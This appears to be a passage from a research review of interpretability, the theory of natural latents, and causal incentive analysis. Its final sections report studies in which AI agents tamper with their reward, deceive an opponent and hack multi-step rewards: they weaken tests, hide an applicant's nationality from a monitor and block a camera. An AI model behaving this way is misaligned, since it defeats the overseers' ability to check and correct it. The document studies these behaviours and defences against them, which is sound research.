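Borobia and colleagues also examined 40 weight matrices from published models, of which 24 were the feature dictionaries of sparse autoencoders and 16 came from a language model's own layers. For each matrix, they compared the least interference that linear readings could achieve to the minimum for any matrix of the same shape.

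Random directions came within 0.05% of the minimum, whereas the 40 matrices exceeded it by 0.6% to 20%. The matrices also needed 4 to 40 fewer active features than a random matrix of the same shape before a linear rule was certain to fail for some feature. The cause is uneven spacing, which leaves some features with less room than others. Sparse autoencoders trained on a copy of a model with random weights came much closer to the minimum in all ten layers tested, so the unevenness seems to come from what the model learned, though this control used only one model.

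Interference close to the minimum doesn't by itself show that a dictionary is well designed. A dictionary that listed the same set of perpendicular directions twice would have exactly the minimum interference, but no reading could tell a feature from its duplicate. The measurements do show that the random directions in the mathematical constructions are an idealisation, and that calculations based on them may be too optimistic about the worst-placed features.

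### More neurons, the same number of connections

Other researchers have clearly cited the superposition results, which have also helped change the questions asked in one line of research. There is weaker evidence that anyone has built a tool that works because of them.

Feature channel coding, developed by Micah Adler, Dan Alistarh and Nir Shavit, comes closest to applying the constructions directly. In Adler and Shavit's design, each output has its own set of neurons, and these sets overlap. Feature channel coding is a way to search for such sets in trained networks using the signs of the weights. For example, a neuron with four weights of 1 and a constant of −3 stays at zero unless all four inputs are on, so it computes their AND. Neurons with the same pattern of signs for those inputs form the channel for that feature. The method requires no activations or additional network, and its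 inventors used it to explain several small trained networks completely. It has not been shown to work on a language model.

Kong, Subramanian and colleagues (2025), in *Expand Neurons, Not Parameters*, a team that includes all three inventors, used the same ideas to improve performance. If features interfere because they share neurons, spreading the same number of connections over more neurons should help. Their method has four steps:

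1. Train a network until it has nearly finished learning.
2. Split each neuron into two or more, and divide its inputs among them.
3. Delete the smallest weights until the number of nonzero parameters is back to what it was.
4. Continue training, and give the original network the same extra training for comparison.

They first tried this on a logical task with eight groups of four inputs, where the answer is "yes" if every input in at least one group is on. The original network had eight neurons and scored 78.7%. Splitting each neuron in two raised this to 99.4% when the inputs in a group stayed together, and to 88.7% when the split was random.

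Even random splits help because they make full collisions between groups rarer. Two groups collide fully in a neuron only if all eight of their inputs reach it. If each neuron keeps half its inputs, this is 2⁸ = 256 times less likely for any one neuron. There are twice as many neurons, so the expected number of full collisions falls by a factor of 128. As the theory suggests, the gains were generally largest with many groups and few neurons, although with eight neurons they levelled off beyond about 16 groups.

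Accuracy also rose on image classification, including in a five-layer network that sorted pictures into the 1,000 ImageNet classes using features from an existing model. These comparisons are fair for an equal number of connections, but not necessarily for equal computing time. Kong and colleagues leave transformers to future work and describe the procedure as an experimental probe, not a method for deployment. They also drew on earlier findings that sparse networks can match dense ones, so superposition theory was not their only reason to expect an improvement. They do little more with Hänni and colleagues' work than cite it.

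### Looking for mechanisms in the weights

The theory had more influence on parameter decomposition, which splits a network's weights into pieces that each do one job. Sparse autoencoders describe only the activations, so researchers still have to work out how the weights produced them. Braun and colleagues proposed looking for the mechanisms in the weights from the start.

They write that their paper builds on the theory of computation in superposition, and two of them, Lucius Bushnaq and Jake Mendel, also wrote *Circuits in Superposition*. The team borrowed the idea that weights can hold more circuits than there are neurons, so a decomposition must be able to find more pieces than a matrix has rows or columns. For example, a layer that stores five features in two dimensions has five mechanisms, but standard matrix factorisation can split it into at most two pieces. This idea changed the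 team's research question, although they also had other reasons for the change, such as the errors sparse autoencoders make in reconstructing activations.

The first version, attribution-based parameter decomposition, trains the pieces so that they add up to the original weights, each is simple, and as few as possible are needed for any one input. It estimates which pieces matter for an input, keeps only those, and trains them to reproduce the network's output. Braun and colleagues tried it only on toy models. It found the five mechanisms in the example above, though slightly shrunken, and a piece for each of the 100 functions in the compressed-computation network. The second success was supposed to show that the method could handle computation in superposition, so Bhagat and colleagues' result makes it less relevant.

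Each piece was as large as the whole network, and the method worked only with carefully chosen settings. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) uses much smaller pieces, each of which reads a single direction in a layer's input and writes a single direction in its output. A second network estimates how important each piece is, from 0 to 1, for the current input. Training multiplies each piece by a random number between its importance and 1, and requires the output to stay the same, so a piece of importance 1 is left alone while one of importance 0 may be removed, halved or kept. This prevents the method from creating a separate piece for every training example, because the unused pieces would spoil the output whenever they were kept. The original tests again used toy models, but *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025) extended the method to small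 transformers.

### From 67 million parameters to eight billion

*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) reported the first decomposition of a full language model, which had four layers and 67 million parameters. Its method, VPD, replaces some of the random multipliers with ones chosen adversarially to do as much damage as possible. VPD found about 10,000 active pieces, of which about 205 mattered for a typical text fragment. Many had recognisable roles, such as responding to forms of the verb "to be".

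One pair of pieces, spread over several attention heads, made the model attend to recent text fragments. Removing the pair's contribution stopped this behaviour in every head that had shown it strongly or moderately. The researchers also changed the model's predictions of emoticons by editing one piece by hand. VPD therefore works, at least on a model of this size.

Bushnaq and colleagues also use an example from the theory to explain why VPD has an extra penalty on pieces that are needed too often. In the hand-built network of *Ping pong computation in superposition*, 64 circuits share layers of 21 neurons, and the weights of eight circuits can add up to what looks like a single piece. A method that only minimises the number of pieces would leave those eight merged.

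The decomposition is far from complete. When the model kept only the pieces that VPD marked as having any importance, it predicted text about as well as the original had after 12% of its training. A 320-step adversarial search could also ruin the model's predictions by adjusting only pieces marked as unimportant. VPD needed fewer active parts for a given accuracy than transcoders, which imitate a network's layers with sparse features and are not based on this theory. This advantage disappeared when both methods had the same training objective, but VPD held up better when judged on an objective it had not been trained for.

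Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026), in *Weights Read and Write Features*, tested VPD on single weight matrices from larger models. They gave a language model five texts, four of which activated the same piece, and asked it to pick the odd one out, a task on which guessing would score 0.20.

| Method | GPT-2 small | Gemma-2-2B | Qwen-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| VPD | 0.37 | 0.20 | 0.22 |
| VPD with a local training signal | 0.43 | 0.25 | 0.24 |
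| Transcoder, treated as a parameter decomposition | 0.54 | 0.29 | 0.60 |
| Cao and colleagues' method | 0.68 | 0.62 | 0.57 |

On the two larger models, VPD scored at or near chance. It still scored near chance when a piece counted as active only above a minimum importance, which should have helped by filtering out spurious examples. The local signal in the second row trains the pieces to reproduce the matrix's own output as well as the whole model's. Cao and colleagues use this signal and also tie each piece to a feature in the activations, of the kind a sparse autoencoder finds. With their method, removing the pieces associated with a chosen feature in Qwen-3-8B affected that feature 6.7 times as selectively as removing random pieces did, compared with 0.9 times for VPD.

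They also decomposed all 72 matrices of GPT-2 small and recovered a known circuit that completes sentences such as "After Anna and Tom had lunch, Tom thanked" with "Anna". This result checks the method but isn't a new finding about the model. The odd-one-out test measures whether a piece has a recognisable theme, which is a weaker requirement than VPD's, under which unimportant pieces must be removable in any combination. Cao and colleagues dropped VPD's requirement after finding that it had mixed or harmful effects. Their method still splits weights into many small pieces, but its success on large models seems to come from the activations and the local signal, which draw little on the theory of computation in superposition.

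## What are natural latents, and do neural networks contain them?

Sparse autoencoders and parameter decomposition split a network into pieces, and a researcher then has to decide whether a piece matches any human concept. It may not, because two systems can make identical predictions with quite different internal variables. The philosopher W. V. O. Quine made this problem famous in his work on scientific theories.

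The problem matters for alignment because developers may want an AI to pursue something people care about. Suppose a hospital wants an AI to improve its patients' health. The AI might have an internal variable for health, or it might only have one for the absence of recorded complaints. If it pursued the absence of recorded complaints, it could succeed by discouraging patients from complaining. *The Plan − 2025 Update* (Wentworth, 2025) proposes that researchers look through an AI's internal concepts for a good target and then redirect the AI's search towards it. This works only if the AI has the right concept and researchers can recognise it.

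*Natural Abstractions* (Chan, Lang and Jenner, 2023) splits the natural abstraction hypothesis into two claims. The universality hypothesis is that many minds, human or artificial, learn similar concepts. The redundant information hypothesis is that these concepts are summaries of information that a system repeats or conserves. The first could be true even if the second is false. Natural latents make the second hypothesis more exact.

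### Mediation and redundancy

A latent is a variable that an agent doesn't observe but uses to explain what it does observe. Take a system with two observable parts, X₁ and X₂, and a latent Λ. Wentworth and Lorell call Λ a natural latent if it meets two conditions:

- Mediation: X₁ and X₂ are independent given Λ, so P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) · P(X₂ | Λ).
- Redundancy: each part alone determines Λ, so Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂) for some functions f₁ and f₂.

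A natural latent contains exactly the information that a system's parts share. For example, suppose X₁ and X₂ are strings of six random bits. The first three bits of X₁ always match those of X₂, and the rest are independent. The three matching bits are a natural latent because they are redundant, meaning either string alone determines them, and they mediate, meaning someone who knows them can learn nothing more about one string from the other. The first bit alone is redundant but doesn't mediate, since the strings have two more bits in common. The whole of X₁ mediates, since someone who already knows X₁ has nothing left to learn from it about X₂, but it isn't redundant, because X₂ doesn't determine its last three bits.

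In a March 2025 version of their paper, Wentworth and Lorell used a weaker redundancy condition, which required only that leaving out any one part lose no information about the latent. The weaker and stronger conditions differ greatly when there are many parts. After 1,000 rolls of a die that may be loaded, any 999 of them give nearly the same estimate of its bias, but a single roll gives very little information about it. To fix this, they treat the first 500 rolls as one part and the last 500 as the other. Using fewer parts also improves the theorem's error bound, which gets worse as the number of parts grows.

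### Why the translation works

The theorem concerns two agents, Alice and Bob, who make the same predictions. Each uses a latent that mediates between X₁ and X₂. Alice's latent is guaranteed to be a function of Bob's, whichever mediating latent he uses, if and only if hers is also redundant.

We can see why redundancy is enough by fixing any value of Bob's latent. X₁ and X₂ are then independent, so f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂) are too. Both equal Alice's latent, so they always agree. Two independent quantities can always agree only if neither varies. Alice's latent therefore has a single value for each value of Bob's, which makes it a function of his.

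Redundancy is necessary because Bob could use either X₁ or X₂ as his latent, as each mediates trivially. If Alice's latent is a function of any latent Bob might choose, it must be a function of X₁ alone and of X₂ alone, which is the redundancy condition.

Real systems rarely meet the conditions exactly, so Wentworth and Lorell also proved an approximate version. The mediation error, ε_med, is the number of bits of information that the parts still share once the latent is known. The redundancy error, ε_red, is the uncertainty, also in bits, that remains about the latent for someone who sees only one part. The theorem then gives

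H(Λ_A | Λ_B) ≤ ε_med + 2ε_red,

where the left side is the remaining uncertainty about Alice's latent for someone who knows Bob's. The mediation error here is that of Bob's latent and the redundancy error that of Alice's. If they are 0.01 and 0.02 bits, Bob's latent determines Alice's to within 0.05 bits.

### Coins and correlated bits

Wentworth and Lorell work through an example in which Carol flips a coin in two batches of 1,000. The coin's bias is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. Carol records the median of each batch, which is whether heads or tails came up more often. The two medians nearly always agree unless the bias is close to one half, and someone who sees only the second batch is uncertain about the first median by 0.058 bits on average. The bias mediates exactly between the batches because the flips are independent given the bias. According to the theorem, the bias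 therefore determines the median to within 2 × 0.058, or about 0.12 bits. The actual error is at most 0.058 bits, because the first batch determines its own median with no error.

The example illustrates the theorem well, but neither variable is a very good natural latent. The two batches share about 3.9 bits of information, and the median accounts for less than one bit, so its mediation error is about 2.9 bits. The bias mediates perfectly, but no finite number of flips can determine it exactly. Rounding the bias makes it easier to recover from one batch but leaves more of the shared information unexplained.

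Some systems have no natural latent, except in a very loose sense. Suppose X₁ and X₂ are single bits, each equally likely to be 0 or 1, that agree 89% of the time. All four combinations are possible, so a variable that each bit alone determines with certainty must be constant, and a constant doesn't mediate between correlated bits. The bits share half a bit of information, and any latent that is a fixed function of them has a total error of at least that amount.

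| Latent | Mediation error (bits) | Uncertainty given X₁ | Uncertainty given X₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| A constant | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| A copy of X₁ | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Whether the two bits agree | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

### A proof that failed and a proof that held

Wentworth and Lorell originally allowed latents with some randomness. Under that looser definition, each part must give as much information about the latent as both parts together, but needn't determine it. For example, temperature affects whether a mirror fogs and whether a person has goose pimples. If both change at about the same threshold temperature, someone who has looked at the mirror learns almost nothing more about the temperature from the person's skin, though neither shows the exact temperature. Temperature is then a random ("stochastic") natural latent, and the corresponding deterministic latent is whether the temperature is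 above or below the threshold.

The coin's bias also comes closer to satisfying the looser definition than the stricter one, though it still doesn't satisfy it exactly. A second, equally long batch of flips adds about half a bit of information about the bias, however long the batches are, because doubling the data halves the variance of the estimate.

Random latents are fairly easy to look for in data. *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)*, an August 2025 post by Wentworth and Lorell, suggests searching for three variables, each of which mediates between the other two. But random latents break the translation guarantee. Alice could attach a private coin flip to her latent, and Bob could not recover the result from his. The March version of the paper avoided this by also assuming that the two agents' latents are related only through the observations. Wentworth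 and Lorell later called this assumption an "ugly and confusing caveat".

They hoped to show that deterministic latents lose nothing important. They conjectured that wherever an approximate random natural latent exists, a deterministic one also exists, with an error at most a fixed multiple of the random one's. In April 2025 they offered a $500 bounty for a proof, and in the August post they presented their own. Alfred Harwood and Jeremy Gillen worked through that proof for about 20 hours and found a fatal flaw, as they describe in *Small Steps Towards Proving Stochastic → Deterministic Natural Latent* (2026). With Lorell's help, they constructed cases in which one step of the proof could increase the error without limit.

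This refuted the proof but not the conjecture. Harwood and Gillen searched numerically over small systems and found that the best deterministic latent had at most about 1.82 times the total error of the best random one. In August 2026 Lorell proved the conjecture after about a month of work with language models, which wrote the proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The proof shows that the ratio of the two errors is at most 1,771. Further work with AI soon lowered this bound to 96 and showed that the best possible bound is at least 1.948.

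A factor of 96 is still too loose for most purposes. If a random latent has a total error of 0.01 bits, the bound guarantees only a deterministic latent with an error below 0.96 bits, which could be as much information as the concept itself contains. The translation theorem doesn't depend on the conjecture, because it assumes a deterministic latent, but whether the conjecture holds affects how often the theorem applies.

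In May 2025, Wentworth and Lorell offered a bounty for answering the related question of whether there is always an approximately deterministic variable that contains all the information two parts redundantly share. There seems to be no published solution. Their *$500 + $500 Bounty Problem* describes the exact redundancy conditions as too restrictive to be of much practical relevance, so the theory's usefulness depends on approximate results like the one sought.

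### Condensation, a rival account

A natural latent is a single variable, but concepts usually come in hierarchies. Sam Eisenstat's theory of condensation, published in 2025, describes how to organise many latents at once. Demski (2025) explains the theory in a review called *Condensation* by imagining an information desk whose clerks look up answers in notebooks. Each notebook is labelled with the questions it helps to answer, and a clerk must fetch every notebook with a relevant label. The aim is to fetch as little text as possible, whatever combination of questions a visitor asks.

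Suppose an answer about fluid mechanics needs 50 pages and one about population dynamics needs 40, and both include the same 20 pages on differential equations. If each subject has one notebook, a visitor who asks both questions needs 90 pages. If the shared pages have their own notebook, the same visitor needs only 70, and a visitor with one question needs no more than before. Ordinary data compression would also remove the duplicate pages, but it might mix everything together so that answering either question required decoding all 70 pages.

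In the mathematical version, the notebooks are latent variables, and the length of the text is entropy, the average amount of information in a variable. No scheme can answer a set of questions by reading less than the joint entropy of the answers, and a perfect condensation reaches that minimum for every set. Eisenstat proved that if two people each come close to the minimum, their latents can be approximately translated into each other. The translation may need to combine a concept with the more general ones above it.

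The two theories are closely related. Any approximate natural latent gives an approximate condensation with at most twice the error, and a condensation gives natural latents in the weaker sense, where one part can be left out. Condensation can describe more structure, such as points that form four clusters within two larger groups, with a variable for each cluster and each group. It also represents the noise in individual observations, which natural latents leave out. But perfect condensation is just as demanding as an exact natural latent, because each answer that a notebook helps with must be enough on its own to determine the notebook's contents.

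### What happened on real networks

In *The Plan − 2024 Update*, Wentworth (2024) says that he and Lorell spent three to four months in late 2023 and early 2024 on an image editor that was supposed to find natural latents inside a trained image generator and let users change them. If these latents matched human concepts, a user could move one person's head without changing the rest of the picture. They chose the easiest and crudest method at every step. The editor "did not work very well", and Wentworth regards the project as a major mistake because it taught them so little.

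Such a crude attempt could have failed for many reasons, so its failure is only weak evidence that the network had no natural latents. Wentworth had earlier said that a similar experiment on a small network for handwritten digits worked quite well. He later explained that the earlier experiment was about as successful as this one, but that he had been content with any natural-looking change to the picture. Several weeks of applying the theory to fluid mechanics also produced nothing notable. By the end of 2025, he and Lorell had turned mainly to looking for the next piece of theory.

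Researchers could test for natural latents directly by choosing two parts of the data, such as separate patches of a photograph, and a candidate variable inside the network. They would then measure how much information the patches still share given that variable, and how well each patch predicts it. *Calculating Natural Latents via Resampling* offers a way, in principle, to find a candidate without guessing. The method redraws every observed variable once, each from its distribution given all the others, and uses the redrawn values as the latent. This requires accurate conditional probabilities, which are hard to obtain for data such as photographs. Nobody seems to have published measurements of both quantities for a variable inside a trained network.

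### Evidence that fits the theory without testing it

Most of the evidence that Wentworth and Lorell cite is about universality. Huh and colleagues proposed the "Platonic representation hypothesis" in 2024. They compared which inputs different networks treat as similar and reported more agreement among more capable networks. This would be expected if networks learn natural latents, but the comparison doesn't identify any latent or measure whether it mediates or is redundant.

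Earlier evidence on universality was mixed. Chan and colleagues note that image classifiers often develop similar circuits and learn to classify examples in a similar order. But they cite a 2014 study by Li and colleagues in which some features of one network were missing from others. In 2023 Chughtai, Chan and Nanda trained networks on an algebraic task and found that they learned different representations in different orders, even with the same architecture and sequence of data. Similar networks can therefore solve a problem with different internal variables, at least when the problem has several good solutions.

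Wentworth and Lorell also mention model merging, in which engineers combine the weights of several models into one that still works. This would be hard to explain if the models had nothing in common inside. But engineers usually merge models that were fine-tuned in different ways from the same trained network, and that shared starting point explains the compatibility without any theory of concepts.

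Convergence between separately trained networks might also come from shared data. The theory partly predicts this, since the theorem assumes that both agents make the same predictions. But text and labels contain human concepts, so two language models may agree because both imitate human writers, rather than because there is only one good way to divide up the world. For a similar reason, Wentworth prefers to study image generators, whose data are closer to the physical world. A stronger test would be to train networks on recordings of physical systems that people have not described or labelled, predict their natural latents from the physics, and then look for those latents in the networks.

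### What a network would have to contain

The theorem implies that a network contains certain natural latents in a weak sense. If two parts of the data have a natural latent, and the network's internal state mediates between them, then the latent is a function of that state. But the function may be very complicated. The proof allows Bob's latent to be X₁ itself, so a network that memorised one patch of a photograph of a bicycle would count as containing the bicycle's colour, even though someone would still have to find the function that extracts it.

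Wentworth acknowledges that natural latents help explain which information a system needs to pass around much more than how the system represents it. The theorem gives no reason to expect a separate direction in the activations for each concept, which is what most interpretability tools look for. It also doesn't match latents to words. Wentworth and Lorell suggest that agents could use words to name natural latents, but the agents would still have to find out which word goes with which latent.

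Critics have also found fault with earlier theorems about natural abstraction, such as the Telephone Theorem. According to this theorem, information that travels over long distances or times must be approximately conserved. Critics pointed out that it holds only in an infinite limit and that, as stated, it doesn't follow from any useful result about finite systems. Wentworth has conceded that some of his early claims were too strong, including the claim that natural abstractions are always low-dimensional. He also says that poor handling of approximation was the biggest problem with his mathematics before natural latents. The approximate translation theorem answers that criticism well, but it doesn't address the lack of experiments.

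A more serious problem for alignment is that the concepts people care about most may not be natural latents. Temperature is an easy case because collisions between molecules quickly erase almost all other information about a gas, and even then a physicist has to choose which details to average over. A commenter on Wentworth's 2025 update argued that concepts such as love and humour depend on how human minds work, so an AI with a different kind of mind might have no use for them. An AI that needs to predict people would probably still learn something about both. But the theorem guarantees a translation only if the concept can be inferred from each of some separate parts of the world, and those parts share no other information once the concept is known. Nobody has identified such parts for love, humour or health.

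## What can a causal diagram reveal about an AI system's incentives?

Researchers use causal incentive analysis to work out what an agent that is good at maximising its reward would have reason to observe or change. They can do this from a description of the system's task alone, without the network they would need to look for circuits or natural latents.

### Decisions, utilities and everything else

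A causal influence diagram consists of nodes joined by arrows that never form a loop. Decision nodes stand for the agent's choices, utility nodes for what it maximises, and structure nodes for everything else. An arrow into a decision node means the agent knows the value of the node at the arrow's start when it decides. Any other arrow means one thing directly affects another.

Everitt, Fox and colleagues, writing for the Causal Incentives Working Group, use the example of Mr Jones, who is deciding whether to turn on his lawn sprinkler. He has seen the weather forecast and knows whether his newspaper has arrived. The weather affects both the forecast and the grass, the sprinkler affects the grass, and his utility is how green the grass is.

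| Incentive | Question | Mr Jones's case |
|---|---|---|
| Value of information | Would the agent do better if it knew this before deciding? | Weather and forecast |
| Response incentive | Does every optimal policy react to changes in this? | Weather and forecast |
| Value of control | Would the agent do better if it could set this? | Weather, forecast and grass |
| Instrumental control incentive | Does the agent's influence on this affect its utility? | Grass only |

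The newspaper is not in the table because it carries no information about the grass. Mr Jones would like to control the weather, but his sprinkler doesn't affect it, so he has no instrumental control incentive on the weather.

A designer can identify these incentives from the arrows. A diagram allows an instrumental control incentive on a variable exactly when a chain of arrows leads from the decision to the variable and on to a utility node, which may be the variable itself. To test for value of control or a response incentive, the designer first deletes arrows into the decision from useless observations, such as the newspaper. Value of control then requires a chain from the variable to a utility node, and a response incentive requires one from the variable to the decision. Value of information needs a more complicated test because information can flow against the arrows. For example, wet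 ground is evidence of rain, although it doesn't cause rain.

Everitt and colleagues proved that no criterion based on the diagram alone can do better than these. The incentive can't arise under any choice of numbers if the chain is missing, but it does arise under some choice if the chain is present. A diagram can therefore rule out an incentive, but can only show that a system might have one.

In a less obvious example than the sprinkler, Everitt and colleagues imagine a university that uses a system to predict applicants' grades from their gender and high school. Race affects which school a student attends, and the school affects later grades, while gender has no effect on grades. The diagram allows a response incentive on race, which the system never observes, but rules one out on gender, which it does observe. Where the incentive on race exists, every optimal predictor would predict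 different grades for some applicants if their race had been different. The university can remove the incentive by withholding the high school from the system.

### A recommender that gains by changing its user

Everitt and colleagues' main safety example is a system that chooses posts for a user and earns reward for clicks. In the diagram, one path runs directly from the posts to the clicks, and another runs through the user's opinions. The second path allows an instrumental control incentive on those opinions.

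Suppose the system can show a balanced feed or a polarising one. The user starts out moderate, and the polarising feed quickly makes him extreme. The table gives invented click counts per 100 posts.

| | Balanced feed | Polarising feed |
|---|---|---|
| Moderate user | 30 | 20 |
| Extreme user | 10 | 60 |

The system chooses the polarising feed because it gets 60 clicks, while the balanced feed gets 30. The polarising feed gets more clicks only because it changes the user's opinions. If those opinions could not change, it would get only 20 clicks and the system would choose the balanced feed.

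The formal definition makes the same comparison by keeping the agent's best decision but giving one variable the value that a different decision would have produced. If this changes the expected utility, the agent has an instrumental control incentive on that variable. Here, a polarising feed combined with the opinions that a balanced feed would have produced yields 20 instead of 60, so the agent has an instrumental control incentive on opinions.

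Everitt and colleagues propose instead rewarding the system for clicks predicted by a separately trained model of the user's original preferences. This removes the arrow from the user's changed opinions to the utility. The balanced feed now scores 30 and the polarising one 20, and the 30 stays the same even if the user's opinions change. The system still has an incentive to raise predicted clicks, so it looks for posts that this user would like.

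The definition doesn't distinguish between changing a user and leaving them alone. If extreme users clicked on only 25 polarising posts, the original system would choose the balanced feed. It would still have an instrumental control incentive on opinions, because the balanced feed gets 30 clicks from a moderate user and 10 from an extreme one. Everitt and colleagues also acknowledge that the diagram can't show which of two incentives is stronger. A designer therefore needs numbers, or at least good judgement, to decide which incentives are dangerous.

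### Ignoring effects along one path

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, turned this redesign into a general method. They call part of the environment "delicate" if it is hard to write a reward for and easy to harm deliberately, as a person's political beliefs may be. A path-specific objective scores each action a by

U(a, Z₀),

where Z₀ is the delicate state that some default action would have produced. The agent gets no credit for effects that pass through the delicate state, and so has no incentive to control it.

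In their simplest example, an agent tries to reach an ice cream before it melts. A long path gives a reward of 1 and a short path gives 10, but a person is standing on the short path, and the agent can push them into a river. An ordinary agent pushes the person and collects 10. An agent with a path-specific objective scores its options as if the person will stay on the path, so it gains nothing by pushing and takes the long path. If the person falls in by accident, it takes the short path. The agent can therefore adapt to changes in the delicate state, here the person's position, without having a reason to cause them.

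Their second experiment shows why removing an incentive may not be enough. In a simulated recommender with ten types of user and ten types of article, users became more interested in whatever they saw. Path-specific objectives slowed this drift in preferences with little loss of accuracy, but didn't stop it. Even random recommendations caused some drift. The method is safe only if the delicate state is also stable, meaning that side effects are unlikely to harm it. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt say this seems hard to prove. Beyond a single step, experiments alone can't determine the path-specific effects, so the designer needs a simulator or further assumptions.

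### Feedback that the agent can alter

*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) uses causal influence diagrams to study when an agent has an instrumental goal of tampering with its reward, and describes designs that remove this goal. *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) develops a related design and tests it on neural networks.

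Suppose an assistant can either help its user, which deserves a score of 5, or press a button, which deserves 0 but adds 10 to the next score it receives. In ordinary training, the assistant gets feedback on the action it has just taken. It scores 10 for pressing and 5 for helping, so it learns to press. Under decoupled approval, it takes one action and asks for feedback on another, chosen independently.

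| Action taken | Score if it asks about pressing | Score if it asks about helping |
|---|---|---|
| Press | 10 | 15 |
| Help | 0 | 5 |

In both rows, helping now scores 5 more than pressing, so training favours helping. The guarantee relies on tampering shifting every score by the same amount. An assistant that could raise only the score for pressing would still have a reason to do it.

Uesato and colleagues tested this in a 3D game about collecting apples, where the distance between two movable blocks stored the agent's feedback. A standard agent tampered in 78% of episodes and earned an average of 1.0. An agent that learned from approval of each action, without decoupling, tampered in 18% and earned 13.4. With decoupling, it tampered in 6% and earned 13.7. An agent that could not alter its feedback also disturbed the blocks in 6% of episodes, so decoupling removed about as much tampering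 as possible. But most of the improvement came from approval. The comparison favours approval because the approval scores came from a network trained on the true rewards.

The diagrams were only part of the background to this method. Uesato and colleagues also build on Paul Christiano's proposal of approval-directed agents, and they prove their results by analysing the learning algorithm's updates rather than a graph. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt later showed that decoupled approval can be understood as a path-specific objective.

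### A definition of deception

Causal diagrams with several agents can also describe deception. Sahbane, Ward and Åslund (2023), in *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, use a definition by Francis Rhys Ward and colleagues. One agent deceives another about a statement if three conditions hold:

- The deceiver intentionally causes the other agent's decision.
- The other agent believes the statement, and it is false.
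- The deceiver does not believe the statement.

An agent's beliefs and intentions can be defined by its behaviour alone. An agent believes a statement if it acts as though it had observed that the statement was true, and would have acted differently had it observed that the statement was false. Roughly, it intends an outcome if it would have been willing to choose another policy had that outcome been guaranteed anyway. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) connects intention to incentives by proving that an agent can intend an outcome only if the outcome lies on a path from its decision to its utility.

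For example, suppose a defender is strong with probability 0.9 and weak otherwise. He gains 2 if his opponent doesn't attack, and 1 for doing what suits his type, which is to stand firm if strong and retreat if weak. The opponent wants to attack only a weak defender, and so attacks only if the defender retreats. A weak defender gets 2 by standing firm and 1 by retreating, so he stands firm, and the opponent acts as if the defender were strong. If the opponent were certain not to attack, the weak defender would retreat and get 3. He therefore stands firm to prevent the attack, which makes standing firm deceptive.

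Sahbane and colleagues trained agents on this game and a second one. Without a safeguard, the agent learned to deceive in both. A path-specific objective that ignored the agent's influence on its opponent prevented deception. But in the second game the agent could score only by informing the other player, so under this objective it learned nothing useful. With a "shield" that tested each new policy against the definition of deception and rejected deceptive ones, the agent found the best honest policy in both games. These games are small enough to solve by hand, and the shield checks every possible situation, which would be impractical in a realistic task.

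### MONA

The most substantial application is Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval (MONA), a training method from Google DeepMind. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) designed it to prevent multi-step reward hacking, in which an agent earns high reward through an undesired strategy that needs at least two steps. For example, the agent might first weaken a test that its later work has to pass.

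Ordinary reinforcement learning credits each action with the rewards that follow it, so it reinforces a first step that makes cheating possible later. MONA credits an action only with its immediate reward and an overseer's approval, which reflects how useful the overseer expects the action to be. The agent can still learn long plans, but only if the overseer can understand why each step is useful.

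| Environment | Ordinary reinforcement learning | MONA |
|---|---|---|
| A language model writes tests for a program, then writes the program | Wrote valid but very easy tests, then poor programs that passed them | Earned less measured reward but did better on independent tests |
| A language model removes the nationality from a loan application, then decides on the loan | Hid the nationality in the tone of its summary and used it | Decided about as well as possible without the nationality |
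| An agent on a grid should push one box into a hole while a camera watches | Blocked the camera and pushed in two boxes | Pushed in one box |

Both methods used the same feedback in the language-model experiments, so the difference came from how far back the training carried the reward. In the loan data, nationality always predicted the right answer and cash flow predicted it 70% of the time, which gave the model a strong incentive to cheat. One summary described an English applicant's finances more negatively than those of an otherwise identical Welsh applicant. The monitor that looked for mentions of nationality almost never detected the cheating.

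The evidence is good for these tasks, but the researchers built them to encourage hacking, and the language models had only two steps. In the programming task, the researchers also told the model to be a bad programmer so that training had something to improve.

In a further loan experiment, Farquhar and colleagues based the approval on what happened when a frozen copy of a model made the loan decision. Hacking returned because the summary could again influence the reward through the later decision. Approval therefore has to come from the overseer's forecast of the outcome, not the outcome itself.

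Producing that approval may be the hard part. In *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, Heath (2026) used the released data from a neural-network version of the box task to confirm that an agent given ordinary training hacked in 91.5% of cases. An agent trained using MONA with ideal approval never hacked and behaved as intended in 99.9% of cases. When Heath replaced the ideal approval with a learned model, the best agent never hacked, but it did the task properly only 11.9% of the time. Heath's runs had at most 3,072 training steps, compared with about a million in the original, so the agent may just have needed more training.

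The causal analysis contributes one theorem to MONA. At each step, an ordinary agent has an instrumental control incentive on all later states and rewards, but a MONA agent has one only on the current state, reward and approval. Farquhar and colleagues call the proof straightforward, and the idea is easy to explain without a diagram: an agent has no reason to arrange future rewards that do not affect its training. The theorem is still useful because it also identifies a remaining danger, the agent's incentive to manipulate the overseer's approval. MONA also draws on approval-directed agents and on earlier work that rewards each step of a model's reasoning. Farquhar and colleagues describe the redesigned recommender as a special case of MONA, so the method does derive in part from the causal work, but the experiments do not show that anyone needed the diagrams to find it.

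MONA doesn't prevent single-step hacks, such as a program that just lists the expected answers. It may also reduce performance, because an agent can't learn a good strategy if the overseer fails to see its value. Farquhar and colleagues advised against using MONA on 2025 systems, whose risks they considered limited, so by their own account it was not ready to pass the use test.

### When the diagram is wrong

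All these results assume that the designer has drawn the right diagram. In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar, Everitt and colleagues (2022) show that even the redesigned recommender can fail. Suppose its click model learned from past users who had already seen polarising feeds and become extreme. The model might then predict 60 clicks for a polarising feed instead of 20, and the system would polarise users again. The diagram looks the same whether the redesign works or fails. Everitt and colleagues had already anticipated part of this problem and suggested training the model to predict clicks on each post as if the user had seen it alone.

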